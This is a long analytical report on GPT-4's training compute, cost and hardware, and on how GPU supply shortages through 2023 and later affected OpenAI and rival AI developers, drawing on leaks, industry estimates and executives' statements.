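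There is no equally good argument for an upper limit. Meta published the parameter count and number of training tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, which imply 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. In July 2024 that model was at least as capable as the original GPT-4, but methods had improved since 2022, so OpenAI could in principle have needed more compute than that for GPT-4. Performance is also only a rough guide to compute. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the compute of models whose compute it already knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

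### What did it cost?

Published estimates of GPT-4's cost range from $40 million to $800 million. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the estimates include, not from disagreement about the hardware.

| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Value the hardware lost during the final run, plus energy | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Rent for the final run at $1 per chip-hour | $63 million | The leak |
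| Rent for the final run at cloud prices | $78 million | Stanford's AI Index for 2024 |
| Value the hardware lost over the model's whole development | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Not specified | More than $100 million | Sam Altman |
| Buying the hardware, plus staff and running costs while making the model | About $500 million | A forum estimate from 2023 |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

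The lowest and highest figures come from the same paper and describe the same machines. Cottier and colleagues assume that AI hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out, so a 95-day run uses up roughly 8% of the cluster's value. That would be about $65 million if the machines were new, but a cluster of 2020-model chips had already lost a good part of its $800 million value when the run began, which lowers the cost to around $40 million. Cloud prices are about twice as high on average, because they include the cloud company's profit and don't reflect the discounts that large customers negotiate. Nobody outside the two companies knows what Microsoft charged OpenAI.

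Altman's figure is the only one from inside OpenAI. He gave it at the MIT event of April 2023, when someone asked whether GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. It is hard to reconcile with $40 million or even $78 million if "train" means only the final run, but it fits much better if Altman meant the whole project. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of hardware for all of GPT-4's development at $90 million. In the four models they studied in detail, hardware made up 47 to 64% of the total cost, and staff made up most of the rest. At those proportions, GPT-4's development would have cost $140 to $190 million. Altman could also have meant the final run at a higher hourly price than the one used in the leak. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would have cost about $115 million.

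The forum estimate covers the money a company must have in hand to make such a model, so it includes the full price of the hardware. It uses leaked projections of OpenAI's spending for 2022, which were $416 million for computing and data and $89 million for staff. This total of $505 million covers all the company's work that year, not just GPT-4, but the author found that the hardware alone would also have cost about $500 million.

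Cottier and colleagues probably arrive at the higher figure of $800 million because they add more for servers and networking, not because they assume more chips. An A100 cost around $15,000, so 25,000 of them come to $375 million. The forum author thought that chips make up about 70% of the price of a cluster, which puts the cluster at roughly $540 million. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of an A100 by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network, which gives about $770 million, or $800 million after rounding. With 15,000 chips, their method would have given only $460 million. The $800 million estimate thus appears to rely on the leaked number of chips, as the $500 million estimate does, so neither is evidence for that number. Guthrie's estimate of "probably larger" than several hundred million dollars is independent and compatible with both.

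### Electricity, water and second-hand machines

Water records provide some evidence of the cluster that doesn't depend on anyone's statements about it. The Associated Press learned from the local waterworks that Microsoft's data centres in West Des Moines, Iowa, took in about 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022, the month before OpenAI finished training GPT-4. That was around 6% of all the water used in the district. Heavy computing requires more cooling, so the figure is consistent with a large training run. But summer heat also increases the need for cooling, and the site housed other machines, so the figure is a poor guide to the run's size.

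Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) wrote in the SemiAnalysis article *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* that the Iowa site was OpenAI's first major training cluster at Microsoft. They believed it held about 25,000 A100s, and thought OpenAI used only two halls of one building, with about 19 megawatts of power. That power estimate is consistent with the chip count. Nvidia rates its server with eight A100s at up to 6.5 kilowatts, so 25,000 chips in 3,125 servers would draw at most about 20 megawatts, and somewhat less in normal use.

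The two numbers are consistent, and if the 19-megawatt estimate is right, those halls could not have powered 40,000 A100s. But the estimate comes from the same newsletter as the leak, SemiAnalysis, and the two share an author. It is an independent check only if SemiAnalysis worked out the power from the building rather than from a chip count it already believed. According to the article with the power estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 at the site. The article does not mention GPT-4, but OpenAI's remark about the "test run" suggests that it used the same system for both.

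Some of the hardware may have been put up for sale in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* reported that Core 4 Solutions was offering 300 racks of used servers for $59.7 million. Lockwood noticed that the listing included a network card that Microsoft designed for its own cloud, and concluded that the servers came from a Microsoft supercomputer. He suggested that this "may have been" the Iowa system because the seller's warehouse is in neighboring Minnesota.

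Lockwood says the sale included 2,400 machines with 19,200 A100s, but the listing data he reproduces has 1,200 machines, which is the correct number for the listing. According to ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026), a Russian report on the sale, each rack holds four computing servers with eight A100s apiece and three management servers. That makes 32 A100s per rack and 9,600 across 300 racks, which matches the total in Tom's Hardware. Both outlets also report 4,200 CPUs, which is consistent with seven servers per rack and two CPUs per server.

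Lockwood's 19,200 is exactly twice 9,600, so he may have counted the same lot twice, or the seller may have had a second lot of the same size. An article from the seller's parent company, which Lockwood also cites, suggests a larger stock. Its title refers to 21,000 GPUs from a single cloud operator, which Lockwood says were a mix of 40 GB and 80 GB A100s.

A stock of 21,000 would fit a cluster that once had about 25,000 chips, after some had failed or gone elsewhere. But the evidence that the hardware came from Iowa is weak. The network card suggests that it came from Microsoft but doesn't identify the building, and Microsoft installed A100s in many places, including for customers unconnected to OpenAI. The mixture of two memory sizes could mean that Microsoft enlarged one cluster in stages, or that the seller bought up several. The warehouse's location in the next state is a reason to investigate,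 but it doesn't prove the connection. Even if the racks did come from West Des Moines, they would show only that Microsoft had owned at least that many A100s there, not how many were used for GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 or for how long.

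## Did the supply of chips delay GPT-4 or make it smaller?

OpenAI trained GPT-4, so a shortage of chips did not stop it. A shortage may have delayed the model by some months, though nobody has published direct evidence of this. There is even less sign that a lack of chips made GPT-4 smaller, because the cluster described in the leak could have trained a larger model.

### Where the time went

GPT-4 came out nearly three years after GPT-3. Some of the dates below are approximate, and the start date of the training run is an estimate based on its leaked length of 90 to 100 days.

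| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI and agrees to build it a supercomputer |
| May 2020 | Microsoft announces the machine with 10,000 V100s, and OpenAI publishes GPT-3 |
| Around early 2021 | Microsoft starts building the A100 machine |
| Early 2022 | OpenAI trains GPT-3.5 on the new machine as a test |
| Late April to early June 2022 | GPT-4's training run begins |
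| August 2022 | The run ends |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |

More training chips would have done little to shorten the last seven months before GPT-4's launch. According to the launch announcement, OpenAI spent six of those months adjusting the model's behaviour, partly in response to testers who had tried to make it misbehave.

The training run took about three months, so once it had begun, extra chips could not have saved more time than that. With 50,000 A100s at the same utilisation, OpenAI would have finished about seven weeks earlier.

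A shortage could have caused more delay in the two years between GPT-3 and the start of GPT-4's training run. Nvidia introduced the A100 in May 2020 and could not make enough at first. Late that year Ian Buck, who ran its data-centre chip business, said the company would need "several months" to catch up with demand (Tom's Hardware, *GPU Shortages Hit Nvidia's Data Center Business*). The A100 is unusually large, which makes it hard to produce without defects. TSMC made it with the same process as the chips in the PlayStation 5 and the Xbox, and each A100 needed 40 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. In February 2021 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors that the company was still "supply constrained" (Datanami, 2021), although he was speaking of the whole business, including gaming cards.

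Microsoft started work on the A100 machine at about this time, and Meta's experience suggests that the chip shortage would have affected it. Meta had 6,080 A100s running by January 2022 and planned to have 16,000 later that year. Meta's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022) says that the pandemic and a worldwide shortage of silicon wafers made it difficult to get GPUs, optical parts and construction materials. Meta took about a year and a half to turn a shared planning document into a working cluster. It did not say how much of that time it spent waiting for chips, but it found them hard to get despite having plenty of money.

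But OpenAI had other work to finish in those two years. According to its announcement, it rebuilt all its training software, then fixed bugs exposed by the GPT-3.5 test run. Getting the A100s six months sooner would have brought GPT-4 forward only if the software had also been ready. Microsoft has never published its order or delivery dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the chips or the software was late.

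Nvidia's supply problems continued into the summer of 2022. AIwire's *NVIDIA Announces Preliminary Financial Results for Second Quarter Fiscal 2023* (2022) reproduces a statement in which the company said its data-centre revenue was a record but fell short of its expectations because of supply chain disruptions. By the end of that quarter, in July, OpenAI already had its chips and GPT-4's training run was nearly over.

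### How much of the supply did OpenAI need?

Nvidia does not publish the number of A100s it sold. From the company's revenue and chip prices, Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 148,000 in February and March 2022 and 226,000 from April to June. GPT-4's 25,000 chips equal 6.7% of that total, or 8.7% if both estimates are at the low end of their ranges.

The cluster's share of all A100s in existence was smaller, because Nvidia had been selling them since 2020 and the sales estimates only start in 2022. If Nvidia sold as many in the 20 months before February 2022 as in the five months after, the cluster held about 3.3% of them. The sales estimates seem reasonable when compared with a separate count. According to Data Center Dynamics, the analysis firm TechInsights found that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs of all kinds in 2023, over a million more than in 2022. Epoch AI's estimate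 of 700,000 A100s would be about a quarter of the 2022 total, which is plausible because Nvidia also sold many smaller and cheaper chips.

The share of existing chips may be the wrong measure, though, because Microsoft had to buy most of its A100s before 2022. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 on the machine, and chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that even in 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to put delivered chips into use. Figures for the number of chips sold in 2021 are missing, but the purchase can be compared with Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $10.6 billion in the year to January 2022, and 25,000 A100s at $12,000 to $15,000 each would have cost $300 million to $375 million, or about 3% of that.

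Nvidia could easily supply an order of that size. The chips could still have arrived late, but Microsoft was a very large customer, and smaller buyers were more likely to go without chips in a shortage.

OpenAI's later growth also suggests that more chips were available to a company willing to pay. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 103,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2023, sixteen months after the GPT-4 run ended. That is 13 times the roughly 7,900 in the GPT-4 cluster, though the comparison overstates the growth somewhat because the later figure includes inference and experiments while the earlier one covers a single cluster. Nvidia was also producing much more by then, and its quarterly sales of leading AI chips rose from about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022 to about 450,000 in the last quarter of 2023.

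Even so, OpenAI's computing power probably grew faster than Nvidia's output during the much worse shortage of 2023. With less competition for chips in 2021, Microsoft could probably have bought more than 3% of the supply. Microsoft had less reason to do so before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed how many people would use such a model.

GPT-4's training run looks small by today's standards. Lee (2025) calculated that one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size a month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

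### What Microsoft found difficult

When Microsoft's executives described building the supercomputer, they talked mostly about getting the chips to work together. According to the Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, in 2019 the company had nothing like what OpenAI needed and was not sure that its cloud service could support such a large machine without breaking.

One difficulty was the network, which has to carry traffic from the whole cluster at once when the chips pool their results. Microsoft had to make sure its equipment could handle this load, and it had to write software that kept both the chips and the network busy. If slow connections had cut GPT-4's utilisation from 34% to 17%, OpenAI would have needed another 25,000 A100s to finish on time.

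Electricity was another problem. Each A100 can draw 400 watts, so 25,000 of them can draw 10 megawatts, and they all start work at the same moment. Microsoft's Scott Guthrie compared this to turning on a microwave, a toaster and a vacuum cleaner together in one kitchen. To prevent outages, Microsoft had to rethink where it placed the servers and their power supplies. It cooled the machines with outside air in cooler places and by evaporating water in hot ones.

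Guthrie did mention one shortage, of cable trays, the metal baskets that hold the cables coming off the servers. Without these cheap parts, expensive chips can sit unused. About two dozen employees met every day to find ways to bring computing capacity into service faster. They designed a new tray that Microsoft could make itself or buy elsewhere, and they packed more servers into existing data centres to avoid waiting for new buildings. But this happened shortly before March 2023, when Microsoft was expanding its cloud for other uses and GPT-4 had been finished for months.

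Most of these problems were engineering difficulties or long delivery times, which a larger supply of chips would not have solved. This explanation fits the dates well, since Microsoft took a year or more to build the machine but needed only a small share of Nvidia's output.

But Guthrie's silence about chip shortages is only weak evidence that Microsoft had no trouble getting chips. Microsoft was selling cloud services, so it had good reason to talk about problems it had solved and little reason to tell customers that it could not get enough chips. Meta bought the same chips from the same supplier at about the same time, and it listed GPUs among the things that were hard to find.

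### Did OpenAI want a larger model?

According to Patel and Wong, OpenAI aimed to use 100 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as it had for GPT-3, but the leaked figure is 68 times. If a lack of chips caused the difference, GPT-4 would be a clear case of scarce hardware making a model smaller.

But OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 with 100 times GPT-3's compute on the chips it had. At 34% utilisation, 25,000 A100s would have taken 137 days, about six weeks longer than the leaked figure for GPT-4's run. At 49% utilisation, slightly above what Google achieved with PaLM, they would have taken 95 days. OpenAI may have stopped because it needed the machine for something else, which would be a kind of shortage, because it was running out of good text, or because the model was already good enough. On the trend measured by Kaplan and colleagues, the extra training would have lowered the prediction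 error by only about 2%.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI missed its target. Patel and Wong did not specify what OpenAI wanted to multiply by 100, and GPT-4's reported parameter count is only ten times GPT-3's. The estimate that GPT-4 used 68 times GPT-3's training compute is uncertain too. The range calculated earlier, which allows for possible errors in the leak, is 22 to 127 times.

Money may have limited the size of the cluster more than supply did, though Patel and Wong wrote that training costs had become "irrelevant" to the largest technology companies. They argued that even hundreds of millions of dollars were trivial for companies that had wasted far more on other projects, such as Meta, which was spending $16 billion a year on virtual worlds. In their view, the only real limit on training was time, because researchers need results soon enough to learn from them and change the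 design. By that reasoning, the six extra weeks would have slowed the research even if the chips had been free.

Their argument fits July 2023 better than the years in which Microsoft and OpenAI planned the computer for GPT-4, because cost mattered then too. In August 2017, OpenAI asked Microsoft for computing power to train a program that played the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, told his chief executive that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter", according to emails reported by GeekWire, and OpenAI went to Google instead. Microsoft was much more generous in 2019, but the hardware for GPT-4, at $500 million to $800 million, was worth at least half of what it invested in OpenAI that year.

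### How memory speed shaped the design

Patel and Wong thought that the cost and speed of inference mattered more than the cost of training, and that this was why OpenAI made GPT-4 a sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model. Their argument goes as follows, with the arithmetic filled in for a model that stores each parameter in one byte:

1. A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read every parameter they use from memory.
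2. Most people read about 250 words a minute, and some reach 1,000. At two tokens per word, a chatbot has to produce between 8 and 33 tokens a second to keep up with them.
3. A dense model with one trillion parameters has to read a terabyte of memory for each token, or 33 terabytes a second for the fastest readers.
4. A server with eight H100s can read about 27 terabytes a second at most, and part of that goes on other work, such as rereading the conversation so far. Patel and Wong therefore put the practical limit for such a server at about 300 billion parameters.
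5. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters but uses about 280 billion for each token. It needs to read about 9 terabytes a second, which is within the 16 or so that even eight A100s can manage.

Serving several users at once lets them share each reading of the parameters, but it does not solve the problem, because every user still has to wait for one reading per token. Adding more servers is of limited help because the connections between them are slow. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) reports that an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with the other chips in its server but only 100 with chips in other servers.

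A dense model would also have been expensive to run. Patel and Wong calculated that eight H100s serving a trillion-parameter dense model at 20 tokens a second would use less than 5% of their arithmetic capacity. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 on older A100s for as little as $0.06 per 1,000 tokens.

These calculations slightly overstate the advantage of the sparse design. Different users' tokens need different parts of the network, so a server handling many conversations has to read more than 280 billion parameters at a time. The full 1.8 trillion parameters also don't fit in one server's memory. Even so, memory speed made a very large dense model impractical for a chatbot.

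This limit comes from the quality of each chip, so a larger supply of A100s would not have removed it. Hardware influenced what kind of model OpenAI built but did not stop it from building one. The sparse design gave GPT-4 about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it uses only 1.6 times as many for each token.

Inference was probably not the only reason for the choice. A dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters, trained on the same 13 trillion tokens, would have taken 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 20 months on OpenAI's cluster. To train it in 95 days, OpenAI would have needed about 160,000 A100s, over 40% of those Nvidia sold between February and June 2022. Supply would have been a barrier to that model, but OpenAI avoided it with a design that it had good reason to choose anyway.

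### Could older chips have trained GPT-4?

Erdil and Besiroglu used a simulation to estimate how large a training run would have been possible in 2012. That year, three researchers trained AlexNet, an image-recognition program, on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming graphics cards. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of 1.58 teraFLOP/s, about 1/200 the peak speed of an A100.

The simulation ignores cost and assumes ideal conditions, with no breakdowns. Each machine holds eight cards, and each card can communicate at 8 gigabytes a second inside the machine and 1 gigabyte a second outside it. Training can take up to three months, and utilisation must stay above 80% of the highest rate the cards can sustain. Some inputs, including that highest rate and the network delays, are guesses.

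Under these conditions, the largest possible run was 10²⁶ FLOP, on 16 million cards. The best arrangement divided the model's layers into 32 consecutive stages, split each layer's main calculation across 512 cards, and ran 1,024 copies of the model, each on different text.

At about $300 each, the older cards would have cost around $5 billion. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the GPUs in GPT-4's cluster cost about $400 million, for 20,000 A100s at $20,000 each. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* uses these figures to claim that the older technology would have cost about ten times as much.

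That comparison exaggerates the difference, because 10²⁶ FLOP is almost five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. A run of GPT-4's size would need about 3.4 million GTX 580s, which would cost $1 billion, two and a half times as much as the A100s. Electricity is a bigger obstacle than price, because at Nvidia's rating of 244 watts each, the cards would draw about 830 megawatts, compared with 10 megawatts for GPT-4's A100s.

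In theory, enough poor chips can therefore replace good ones, but this makes supply matter more. The simulation does not model whether anyone could have made 16 million GTX 580s, more than four times the number of data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023. Better chips reduced the number needed to 25,000, which one supplier could deliver and two halls of a data centre could hold.

Nobody in 2012 would have known how to train a model like GPT-4 on the cards anyway, because researchers did not invent the transformer, the kind of network behind the GPT models, until 2017. That year Meta designed a cluster that eventually held 22,000 V100s. If its memory and network could have handled so large a model, the cluster could have done the computation for training GPT-4 in about nine months at GPT-4's utilisation, or about 15 months at GPT-3's lower utilisation. Meta was instead using it to run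 35,000 separate training jobs a day.

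## What did the GPU shortage of 2023 hold back?

The worst shortage of AI chips came after OpenAI had trained GPT-4, so it could not have delayed that run or made it smaller. ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100s in early 2023, and some buyers faced waits of up to a year before supply eased in early 2024. The shortage did slow OpenAI's products. It probably also slowed some of OpenAI's rivals, though this would explain only part of the gap between their models and GPT-4.

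### Who wanted H100s?

*Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), published on the blog GPU Utils that August, is a widely read estimate of demand. Pascal talked to executives at cloud companies, founders of AI start-ups and researchers, many of them anonymous, and added figures from interviews and company announcements. Pascal called the numbers "ballparks and guessing".

| Buyer | H100s wanted |
|---|---|
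| OpenAI | 50,000 |
| Inflection | 22,000 |
| Meta | 25,000, or possibly 100,000 or more |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, for their clouds | 30,000 each |
| CoreWeave, Lambda and other smaller clouds | 100,000 in total |
| Anthropic, Character, Helsing and Mistral | 10,000 each |

Pascal's total was about 432,000 chips, worth some $15 billion. The rows in the table add up to that only if Meta wanted 100,000 chips; if it wanted 25,000, the total is 357,000. Some chips are also counted twice, as Pascal acknowledged, because start-ups such as OpenAI rent from the cloud companies in the table. Without the six start-ups, which together wanted 112,000 chips, the total is 245,000 to 320,000, depending on the figure for Meta. The estimate also omits Chinese companies, whose demand would raise the total.

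Nvidia was soon selling that many chips in a few months. The market research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia sold nearly half a million A100s and H100s between August and October 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. Buyers of H100 servers still faced waits of 36 to 52 weeks, so demand was either larger than Pascal thought or still growing.

Resale prices rose too. *GPU Shortage Intensifies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an original price of around $33,000 for an H100 and second-hand prices of $40,000 to $51,000 on eBay. These prices indicate scarcity but are a poor guide to what frontier developers paid, because eBay sellers offered single cards and developers wanted servers with eight linked chips.

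### Why couldn't Nvidia just make more?

TSMC could produce enough processors for Nvidia but was short of advanced packaging capacity. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors on 20 July 2023 that the company had no problem with the "front-end part", meaning the processors themselves, but that packaging capacity was very tight. AI processors brought in only about 6% of TSMC's revenue at the time, and the company expected its total revenue to fall 10% that year because demand for other chips was weak.

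The packaging method is called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. In an H100, it joins one very large processor to the six stacks around it, five of working memory and one dummy, according to SemiAnalysis. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that demand for CoWoS had suddenly tripled within a year, and estimated that the company could meet about 80% of its customers' needs (reported in TechPowerUp's *TSMC Prediction*). DIGITIMES Research projected a larger gap for high-end AI servers, with supply falling more than 35% short of demand in 2023 even though shipments were growing fivefold to about 172,000.

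TSMC planned to double its CoWoS capacity in 2024. Wei expected the shortage to ease towards the end of that year, and Liu expected it to ease a few months later. Pascal heard from one source that an H100 took about six months from the start of manufacturing to sale, so any added capacity would have taken about that long to help buyers. High-bandwidth memory was another possible limit, because Nvidia bought all or most of the H100's memory from one firm, SK Hynix.

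The shortage eased sooner than TSMC had forecast. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2023 that the company had found additional packaging suppliers and expected supply to increase every quarter through the following year (MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*). By February 2024, waiting times had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months, according to a UBS note that TechSpot described. TrendForce (2024) reported that companies with large stocks of H100s had begun to resell them.

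Those resales suggest that some buyers had ordered more than they needed. An executive at a small cloud company had told Pascal that scarcity made companies treat chips as a competitive advantage and hoard them, which made chips scarcer still. Nvidia's Charlie Boyle told VentureBeat that the company was "building plenty" and blamed much of the shortage on stock that cloud providers had already promised to other customers. Boyle had a reason to play down the problem, and TSMC's statements show that the physical shortage was real, but hoarding probably made it worse.

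Nvidia also chose who got its chips. According to Pascal, it raised prices only part of the way to the level at which demand would match supply, and gave each customer an allocation. It preferred well-known companies and promising start-ups, and was reluctant to supply large numbers of chips to cloud providers that were designing competing chips. CoreWeave, in which Nvidia had invested, had more H100s than Google's cloud. Two developers with the same budget could therefore have very different waits.

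### What did OpenAI postpone?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "we're so short on GPUs, the less people use our products, the better". The remark, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, has become the best-known evidence of the shortage. Altman was replying to Senator Jon Ossoff, who had warned about companies that design products to keep children using them. Altman wanted to show that OpenAI had no such motive, so he may have exaggerated. In any case, he was talking about inference, because heavy use ties up the chips used to answer users.

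Raza Habib, who ran the software company Humanloop, gave a more detailed account of a meeting he attended between Altman and about 20 developers at around the same time. *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (Habib, 2023) describes mostly problems with inference. Developers complained most that OpenAI's service was slow and unreliable, and Altman blamed most of this on the lack of GPUs. OpenAI also had too few chips to offer private copies of its models to more customers, who had to commit $100,000 in advance to get one.

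Three product features were waiting for chips as well:

- OpenAI could not offer the version of GPT-4 that reads 32,000 tokens at once to more people. The model compares every token with every other, so a text four times as long needs 16 times as many comparisons.
- OpenAI had demonstrated image input at GPT-4's launch, but Altman did not expect to offer it to everyone until 2024.
- Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model using a customer's own examples, was short of chips partly because of OpenAI's methods. The company had not yet adopted techniques such as LoRA, which train a small set of added parameters and leave the rest of the model alone.

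These delays were fairly short. In November 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo, which could read 128,000 tokens and accept images. Fine-tuning involves some training, but none of the postponed features required OpenAI to train a new frontier model.

The evidence about training is thinner. Altman told Senator Josh Hawley at the same hearing that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. He did not say why. In an interview that month, he said OpenAI was short of chips for both inference and training but would rather have more for inference if it had to choose, according to Pascal. Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora and an OpenAI board member, also said the shortage was limiting model training in ways outsiders could not see. Neither named a model that was delayed or made smaller because of the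 shortage.

By the end of 2023 OpenAI probably had enough chips for a much larger run. A third of its estimated 103,000 H100-equivalents, at 35% utilisation, could have performed about 10²⁶ FLOP in 95 days, nearly five times GPT-4's training compute. But Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 Turbo took only 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as GPT-4. The shortage may still have made OpenAI less willing to start a larger run, because it would have taken chips away from users and experiments.

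### How long did rivals take to catch up?

If chip supply determined who caught up with GPT-4, developers that made their own chips or ordered early should have caught up first. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with release dates and developers' statements about their hardware.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | About 25,000 A100s, according to the leak |
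| Inflection-2 | Announced November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 5,000 H100s |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | February 2024 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Google's own TPUs, number unknown |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Unknown |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Rented, number unknown |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Up to 16,000 H100s |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | H100s rented from Oracle |

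The order roughly fits the prediction. Inflection, another company in which Nvidia had invested, got H100s early and was the first of these rivals to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's total. Google, which used its own chips, was the first to clearly pass GPT-4's total, eleven months after GPT-4's release. Anthropic may have matched GPT-4 a month later with Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI considers the two models similar in scale, but its estimate of Opus's compute is rough because it was inferred from test scores.

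But Google is also the best evidence that chips were not the whole explanation. It did not need H100s to train its models, and it had a lot of computing power before the shortage began. In May 2022 it announced a group of TPU clusters in Oklahoma with a combined peak speed of 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At the 46% utilisation Google had achieved with PaLM, those machines could have trained GPT-4 in about 59 days. Some of them were for cloud customers, but Google could have made room for such a run. It did not merge its two AI laboratories until April 2023, after ChatGPT's success, and it was still training Gemini in May.

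Meta also had enough chips for a run of GPT-4's size. According to Pascal, it had about 21,000 A100s, which at GPT-4's utilisation could have performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 110 days. Meta used them for many other purposes, and training Llama 2, its main language model of 2023, took only 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of GPT-4's training compute. Omdia expected Meta to receive 150,000 H100s by the end of that year, according to TechSpot's *Server shipments for 2023 are down but revenue is growing*. Training Llama 3.1 required about a ninth of that number. Llama 3.1 therefore came late mainly because Meta decided late to train a model that large, although waiting for H100s may have added some months.

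Inflection's experience shows that chips alone were not enough. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, expected to have 22,000 H100s running by December 2023. At 35% utilisation, that cluster could have matched GPT-4's training compute in about a month. But Inflection-2.5, released in March 2024, was trained with only about 10²⁵ FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate. Later that month, Suleyman and most of the staff left for Microsoft.

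For other developers, money and time are simpler explanations. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, and Claude 3 Opus came out less than six months later. Mistral and xAI were founded in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI had trained GPT-4, so much of the time they took went on hiring researchers, raising money and writing software. The Chinese developer Zhipu passed 10²⁵ FLOP with GLM-4 in January 2024, before Anthropic, even though American export rules prevented it from buying H100s.

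### Who lost more time?

The waiting times put a rough upper limit on the delay the shortage caused. If an H100 order took 8 to 11 months at the worst point and 3 or 4 months once supply eased, the shortage added about four to eight months. That is a large part of the 11 to 17 months by which most rivals' models followed GPT-4, but only a developer that ordered at the worst time and had everything else ready would have faced the full delay. Some start-ups could rent sooner. Pascal estimated that a start-up asking for 5,000 H100s in August 2023 would get most of them within four or five months and the rest by about six.

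The extra months mattered more to newcomers than to OpenAI, which already had a model to sell and a powerful partner, Microsoft, to buy its chips. DIGITIMES Research expected Microsoft to obtain more high-end AI servers than any other company in 2023. Pascal reported that most of the H100s in Microsoft's cloud were going to OpenAI, and one anonymous source said that Microsoft's own employees had to queue for GPUs. New developers also needed more chips than OpenAI had at the start. OpenAI had found its first customers with smaller models, but by 2023 a newcomer had to offer something better than GPT-4 for at least some uses, and had to find the hardware while other companies were also trying to buy it.

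## Has supply limited the models trained since GPT-4?

Supply has probably not limited the size of the largest training runs. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were each using more than a million H100-equivalents, several times what the largest known run needed. Chips ran short again in 2026, but the shortage mainly affected users and, less visibly, research experiments.

### GPT-4.5

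OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, at first only to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Altman explained that "we've been growing a lot and are out of GPUs", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025). He said OpenAI would add tens of thousands of GPUs the next week and then offer the model to those who paid $20 a month.

This remark was about inference. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4.5 and needed chips to run it for more people. The model was unusually expensive to run. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* lists OpenAI's prices as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices for GPT-4o, an earlier and probably much smaller model. The shortage Altman described delayed access for most paying users by about a week.

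The people who trained GPT-4.5 described other problems in a 2025 podcast, which Lockwood excerpts. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team was aiming for another tenfold jump and that the compute it needed "was not available as part of one cluster". So OpenAI had to train the model across several clusters at once, which it had not done for GPT-4.

OpenAI probably had enough chips in total to train a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. That is about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes roughly 74,000 H100s at 35% utilisation for 95 days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 386,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2024. But those chips were spread across different sites, so the size of the available sites and the network between them limited training.

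Getting the clusters to work together also took time. Early in the run, the team's status tracker showed an estimated training time of two years. The estimate fell to a manageable length as engineers fixed faults during the run. Tootoonchian thought that OpenAI's software had been at the limit of what it could handle, and he most wanted better tolerance of hardware faults for the next tenfold jump.

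Another member of the team said that up to and including GPT-4, OpenAI had been in a largely "compute-constrained environment", whereas from GPT-4.5 onwards it was in some respects "much more data bound". This is rare testimony from inside OpenAI about GPT-4, and it is some evidence that hardware was a limit. But the speaker was explaining which resource researchers had tried hardest to conserve, and did not say whether compute was scarce for lack of chips, money or a finished cluster. The implication for GPT-4.5 is clearer, because if good text was running short, doubling the number of chips would have improved the model less than it once did.

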